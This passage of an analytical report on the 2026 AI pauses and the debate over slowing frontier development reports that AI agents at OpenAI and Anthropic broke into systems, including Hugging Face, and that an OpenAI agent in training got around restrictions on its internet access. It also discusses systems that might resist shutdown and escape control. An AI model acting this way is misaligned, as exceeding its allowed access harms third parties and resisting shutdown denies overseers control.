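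If-then commitments are also easier to accept than an immediate pause. Supporting a pause means believing that developers should already stop, and few developers believed that in 2023. An if-then commitment only requires them to agree on what they would do if tests revealed a danger, and it restricts them little if the danger never appears. Karnofsky admitted that the early commitments were often vague and poorly justified. He suggested that critics look instead at how often companies revised them, though a company that can easily revise a commitment can also weaken it.

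In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the model back anyway. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. This is good evidence that the company would accept a short delay, but a delay of several months would be a much greater sacrifice.

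In the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The exception reflects the worry that pausing would hand the lead to a careless rival. But Amodei has said that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so any of them could usually argue that its lead was too small for it to pause.

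According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei had hoped that the original policy would pressure competitors into making similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. That was a success, but each company wrote its own conditions and could not be sure that the others would keep theirs.

### The summer of 2026

At the start of 2026, Amodei seemed unlikely to call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as affirming Anthropic's commitment to the race, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. In July, however, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

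Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

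OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It set no date for resuming training and said only that it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns.

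### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that since roughly that summer, AI had been improving drastically faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

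Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 researchers had much more to learn from existing models, which is the argument for slowing down later rather than earlier.

He was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

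- companies give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The other steps are harder because competitors who agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

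Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse of a new model, but not from a model that escaped its developer's control during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents had.

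Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example shows that a company can be cautious without an agreement, but rivals have no way of knowing whether Meta will be cautious next time. Amodei's plan is meant to remove that uncertainty.

President Trump, who regarded AI as a race, refused too. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that suspicion more plausible by asking Washington to keep its export controls on China while seeking China's cooperation. In response to Trump, he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. The two governments did agree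 in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of Amodei's third step.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It brought in Meta and xAI, which had promised less than Anthropic, but it did not require anyone to slow down.

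### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. He announced that Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", which moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Gangwar (2026) correctly described this as a delay in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, but Freedom Bunker wrote in the headline of *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the company had halted its next model.

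Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. This is a separate measure, although Scripps News put it in the headline of *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither measure halts development. According to the Russian outlet Profile, Amodei said in a note that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

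Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was using the time to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

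The company also began waiting 14 days before letting anyone use each new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait between generations of models would have more effect as AI speeds up the rest of the work, because the wait would not get any shorter. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that developers take 180 days to build one generation, and that each generation halves the time needed to build the next. Ten generations would then take just under 360 days. A 14-day wait between generations would lengthen this to about 486 days, a 60-day wait to about 900 and a 90-day wait to about 1,170. In practice the older models could continue their research during the wait, so the real effect would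 be smaller.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worried that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

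OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

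OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, which are commercially sensitive. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer could therefore make a system considerably more capable while staying within the limit. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

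The accord and the two proposals differ most in who would make developers comply.

| | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The companies and the president | Congress | Developers, by agreement |
| Who checks | An outside auditor chosen under the accord | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Nobody named |
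| If a developer breaks them | No legal penalty | Regulators could block training or release | No penalty named |

### How long the pauses lasted

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that developers can stop voluntarily despite competition. Two of the leading developers stopped valuable work, and OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". In 2023, no developer publicly stopped in response to FLI's letter. The companies may have acted differently in 2026 because they had seen their own systems misbehave, so their reason to stop did not depend on a forecast.

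These pauses are much weaker evidence that a voluntary halt can last. Those with a stated length were only weeks long. Even the longest of these, Anthropic's delay, will be less than a quarter of the six months FLI had asked for unless the company extends it. Most of the pauses also covered only part of a company's work, and each company decided by itself when to resume.

A six-week delay now means giving up more progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, Anthropic gives up about as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in twelve weeks a year earlier, but its safety staff still get only six weeks.

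The developers also failed to slow down together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, even though Hassabis had supported Amodei's call in September. Google may have thought its safeguards were good enough, in which case the releases were compatible with pacing, but without common standards or outside checks, its rivals could not tell. OpenAI itself complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

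### Motives and enforcement

Anthropic's critics suspected that Amodei wanted a slowdown because it would help his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that in September Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader gains if everyone slows by the same amount, since its rivals lose their chance to catch up. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

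Anthropic raised $81 billion in the share sale on 19 November and announced its delay eleven days later, when it no longer needed to attract buyers for that sale. Amodei called the delays costly. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but it had been swinging widely since the sale, so this does not show that investors welcomed the news. Anthropic's motive is hard to establish from such evidence, but it matters less when independent evaluators can see what a company does, and Anthropic began working with METR in October.

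Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that established companies could afford the lawyers that strict rules require and would use those rules to keep newcomers out. This is a reasonable worry about any licensing system. Amodei's proposals would mainly burden companies already at the frontier, though a new company would face the same costs once it got there. He has also argued that states should be free to pass stronger laws than Congress and that companies that follow the rules should still be open to lawsuits, and a company that wanted regulation only for its own protection would probably oppose both.

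The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem. Anthropic had already dropped one promise to pause when it became inconvenient, and its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants for everyone. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap between the two waits to pressure from investors and competitors. Mowshowitz thought the evaluators at the companies were doing useful work but had not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies were protecting trade secrets. He also doubted that mandatory risk reports would achieve much if a company was determined to satisfy only the letter of the law.

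Amodei agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, which is why he asked for a law. The voluntary steps could still make a law easier to write, because legislators can see which checks work and what they cost. They could also make a law seem less urgent, because officials who hear that companies are already pausing, giving evaluators access and signing accords may conclude that companies can be left to regulate themselves.

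FLI welcomed pacing but said it was not enough. A company could reach superintelligence slowly and still do so without the scientific consensus or public support that FLI's 2025 statement requires. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks its benefits are too great to give up, and he believes people can build it safely. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

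Only the concern about authoritarian states would disappear if every country joined a pause. Mowshowitz therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If so, he and FLI mostly disagree about whether other countries can be persuaded to join. If not, they disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, and Mowshowitz found that the essay didn't explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can do so.

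## The case against the turn to policy and pauses

Dario Amodei and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) disagree about whether to slow down or stop, but both think superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify restraint. Many critics don't accept that. Some study the harm AI already does and think the movement has asked governments to solve the wrong problem. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for governments to manage with ordinary policy, or think restrictions would do more harm than they prevented.

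### Harm to people now

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" objected to FLI's pause letter in a 2023 statement from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and stealing data, that synthetic media were damaging public information, and that a few people were gaining too much power. Their examples included artists whose work companies had taken and workers who developed post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of AI systems. A pause on larger models would have helped none of these people, because companies could have kept selling their existing models.

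Gebru and her co-authors thought that warnings about "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to blame the machine instead of the company that built and sold it. Such warnings also made the products sound more capable than they were, which was free advertising. They wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. They also rejected the idea that society could choose only the pace of AI development, since companies were pursuing it for profit and governments could redirect them.

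Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The statement exaggerated when it claimed that FLI had addressed none of the current harms. FLI had asked for watermarks, liability and help in coping with disruption to democracy, and the critics agreed with some of its recommendations. But FLI had not mentioned exploited workers or artists.

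In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres criticised the ideas behind the movement. Their acronym covers seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and argue that its racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested properly. Following this advice would stop more work than the pause FLI called for in 2023.

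A common answer is that people can worry about both kinds of harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this argument in response to *Nature*'s editors, who had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment than talk of extinction, and probably caused much of that talk too. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract people from current harms, but they can do that without mentioning extinction.

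Some company executives have made the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could draw attention away from more immediate problems. He would have had little reason to discourage talk of extinction if it flattered every AI company.

### The distraction experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about present harm. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited all participants through the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced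 for gender and political ideology.

Participants in three of the groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

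Hoes and Gilardi then asked whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how ratings of *immediate* harms changed among people who had read about existential risks. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, they adjusted the p-values to account for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

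| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

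Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But participants in the third experiment still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

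*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

A participant in the experiments can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose which hearing to hold. The experiments also measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, while campaigners and journalists may influence a legislator for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

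Government actions in late 2023 are mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction distracted officials from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. An international meeting has some reason to concentrate on dangers no country can handle alone, so the summit does not prove that officials had lost interest in other harms.

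Researchers who study AI's present harms have continued to develop their case. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues that people should think less about the worst possible outcome and more about how institutions use AI, since any future, good or bad, would have to develop from that use.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may transform society but expect the change to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and people and organisations gradually learn to use them. Faster invention does not remove the delays in the later stages.

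Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign whole factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

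Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs", so they disagree with both the movement's early researchers and its later campaigners. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Stronger defenses for hospitals and power grids, for example, help against attacks by both AI systems and ordinary criminals.

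Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone who agrees with them about the median could still want insurance against much faster change, as the 2015 research agenda recommended. They would answer that resilience is that insurance, and that drastic restrictions would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Choosing between their position and FLI's therefore requires judging how likely much faster change is, and whether resilience would help if it happened. Stronger computer security would help against stolen passwords or a new virus, but it is harder to see how people would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

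Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 to answer the journalist Derek Thompson. He had accepted their economic argument but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it:

- restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm;
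- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- avoids the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

They write that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspection, even though enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and anyone can soon get models almost as capable as the best. Keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals would therefore require governments to restrict models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). They might later have to license each release or limit where researchers can travel. If all this delayed criminals by only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences.

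They admit that governments have done a poor job of building resilience. It needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They expect governments that neglect resilience to end up taking extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

Two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack supports their case for stronger defences but counts against their 2025 claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, and that the speed of technical progress was therefore not directly relevant. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test that involved no customer. Most of the May essay is also about criminals misusing tools that someone else made. By their own criteria, a rule that slows a developer because its own agents have broken into another company would be much less extraordinary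 than a ban on publishing a model, because it burdens the party responsible and responds to harm that has already happened.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges their reasoning from history by arguing that a technology can spread gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike any before it, but it supports some of their policy conclusions. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. People who want such laws can therefore accept the argument about superintelligence.

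### Competition, benefits and China

Business critics often argue first that regulation would reduce competition. A safety licence that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Even a rule that exempted small companies could shut out frontier developers that release their models' weights if it required them to monitor users or withdraw a model later, because they can do neither after release. Such a rule would protect companies that keep their models private from some of their cheapest competitors.

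Lost benefits are harder to estimate because nobody can count inventions that never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read everyone's encrypted messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. Courts and later officials reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Supporters of a pause can reply that AI is different because encryption software never broke into a company on its own. But the officials of the 1990s also feared a plausible danger, and their rules would have made ordinary people less safe.

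Critics cannot easily combine this objection with Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable. If businesses need decades to make full use of AI, a six-month halt in training larger models would do them little harm, since they would still be learning to use existing models. The halt would do more harm in fields such as mathematics or drug discovery, where a better model might produce results at once.

Critics point to China and argue that a country that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns the United States against slowing its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think a hostile state could match the best models within months, in which case a pause in one country could eliminate its lead. This is a strong objection to a pause by the United States alone, though not to an international one.

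Shazeda Ahmed, who studies Chinese technology, doubts that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she recalls that in the 1980s people in the American military and at Stanford portrayed a Japanese AI programme as a bid for world domination, with little evidence, and that this helped raise money for military research. When she asks people in China whether they feel they are in an arms race with the United States, they often say no. An American official could learn something about public debate in China from these conversations, but not how quickly Chinese laboratories will train their next models.

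### How the field formed its beliefs

Ahmed has also studied AI safety itself. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the field's members came to share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied this in web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed said on the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that she and four colleagues at Princeton began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

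They describe a typical route into the field, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company building language models and keeps up with safety research on the forums. Ahmed says that much of this research has no peer review and that people build on one another's posts very quickly. Members have also set up their own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, whose findings then reach journalists and officials. Ahmed considers this normal for such institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, the field escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

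None of this shows that AI is safe. People can learn something true from a campus group, and Gebru and Torres's history of AGI cannot settle whether a superintelligence would obey its developers. But the social history does affect how much weight to give to agreement. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same books and forums. Their average is then only about as reliable as that of two independent forecasters, since 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) is about 2. A survey of people inside the field should therefore persuade an outsider much less than its size suggests.

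The same discount applies to the field's critics, who also share books, conferences and funders. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately did not study them in depth, so their paper cannot show that safety researchers are more insular than anyone else. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, the belief that AI needs little regulation has social origins too. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as a record of what an agent did during a test, avoids much of this problem for all sides.

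### New alliances

By 2026 some people who had dismissed the warnings about extinction were working with FLI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called those warnings a "ghost story" in June 2023 and complained that people were using them to divert attention from what regulators needed to fix. She later endorsed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Whittaker now expects superintelligence to kill everyone, since most of the declaration is about other matters. FLI may have moved further towards its critics than she has towards FLI. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors complained that FLI was ignoring the concentration of power, and three years later FLI made that one of its main subjects.

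In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, who have not joined the campaign for a ban, listed several policies that both they and people who consider AI abnormal support, including transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They complained that the federal government had yet to take concrete action even on these.

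## Is technical research on course to be ready in time?

People who doubt that superintelligence is dangerous have no deadline for alignment research to meet. Among those who take the danger seriously, someone who says that research will not be enough may mean any of three things:

- researchers will never find a way to make superintelligence safe;
- they will find one, but only after a company has built superintelligence;
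- they will find one in time, but developers will not use it.

Of the doubts about safety research, only the belief that it will fail is a loss of confidence in research itself. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have come closest to claiming that it will fail. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks safety research is falling behind, so he wants to slow AI development until it catches up. The short life of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports a different worry, that a company will neglect safety research regardless of what the research might have found. A delay would give researchers more time, but only a law or a very strong promise would make a reluctant developer adopt an expensive method.

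The three claims are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same estimate of risk. In an invented example, Ann sees a 90% chance that people can find a solution, a 50% chance that they would then find it in time, and a 50% chance that developers would then use it. Her chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. Ben puts the same three chances at 25%, 90% and 100%, which also gives 22.5%. If surveyed only on the chance of catastrophe, they would give the same answer, but they should want different policies. Ann thinks people can probably find a solution, so she should want more time for research and a law requiring developers to use the solution. Ben doubts that they can find one, so he should want nobody to build superintelligence at all.

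### How many people work on it

Stephen McAleese estimated the size of the field in 2022 and again in September 2025. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 |
| Technical share of the total | 75% | 55% |

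Technical research doubled during the turn to policy, but its share of the field fell because the rest grew fivefold.

McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and an AI search tool, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. He found 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year. The number of non-technical staff grew by roughly the same number each year until about 2023, the year of the pause letter, and faster after that. His earlier model had predicted 484 technical staff by 2025, but he found 620. Either the field grew faster than he had expected or his second search found groups the first had missed, so the doubling is only approximate.

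Of the 489 people on McAleese's list of non-technical staff, 79, or 16%, worked for organisations he classed as advocacy groups, while 85 worked for three government bodies in London, Brussels and Washington. Someone who joined the policy side of the movement was therefore more likely to study rules or help write them than to campaign. MIRI is the clearest case of a move from research to advocacy. It leaves the technical list in 2024 with ten researchers and joins the non-technical list as an advocacy group with five staff. But the largest team on the technical list, with 50 people, belongs to Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, so policy work has created research jobs as well as competing for researchers.

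Readers found that the count was too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it missed many academics who work on safety without calling it that. His group had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and McAleese had left out several Chinese institutes. A researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence said perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on advanced AI. If these errors are typical, technical research has lost less of its share than the totals suggest.

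The figures for AI companies are the least certain. McAleese put the combined technical safety staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at 90. Five developers answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that included a question about the size of their technical safety teams, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, over twice the 40 safety researchers McAleese had found there. Some of them will work on security rather than safety, but a single decision by a large company can evidently change the size of the field.

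In the earlier worked example, researchers whose output grew by 30% a year needed about 4.9 years to finish 1,000 units of work. With growth of 21% a year, they would need about 5.6 years. The number of researchers doubles in a little over three and a half years at that rate, whereas METR estimated in November that Anthropic had taken one year to double the speed at which it improves its models. These figures favour the view that research will be late. But the number of researchers is a poor measure of progress, since a good idea or a better tool can contribute more than another hundred researchers.

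### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, where Katja Grace works, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

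One survey question asked for the chance that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording comes from the previous survey, as quoted in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, but the surveys differ little from one another, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A year earlier the median had been 5%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

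Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. The models were probably trained on the published surveys, so their answers are not independent evidence. The human answers in the previous survey ranged from 0% to 100%, and that range is a better indication of how little anyone knows.

The question does not distinguish Ann from Ben. The answers about remedies are a little more informative, since 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. Someone sure that research would fail would have little reason to want more of it. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. So in December 2024 about twice as many of these researchers wanted more safety research as wanted a slowdown.

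They also expected less time for it than before. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. However, the answer for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey's team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. A researcher deciding how urgent alignment is could reasonably distrust both dates.

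The sample probably also has too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. Respondents also answered before the incidents and pauses of 2026. The publication Cybernews ran a newer survey in the first nine days of October, but it had only 103 respondents. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which may describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. These figures may reflect a real change since 2024, but the samples and questions differ too much to be sure.

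The Cybernews answers also suggest that safety researchers might have longer than they fear. About 52% of respondents thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, although 22% thought it already existed. If a breakthrough is necessary, nobody can schedule it, and alignment researchers could gain years even without a pause in AI development.

### Why they disagree

Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9.3%, about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

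He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents thought of AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest thought of advanced AI as an agent that would want to preserve itself and might escape control. The first group has reason to be relaxed about research because it sees the off switch as a safety method that already exists, but if a capable system will resist being switched off, researchers have to solve that problem before anyone builds one.

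Respondents rated several statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5. The table gives the average in each group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
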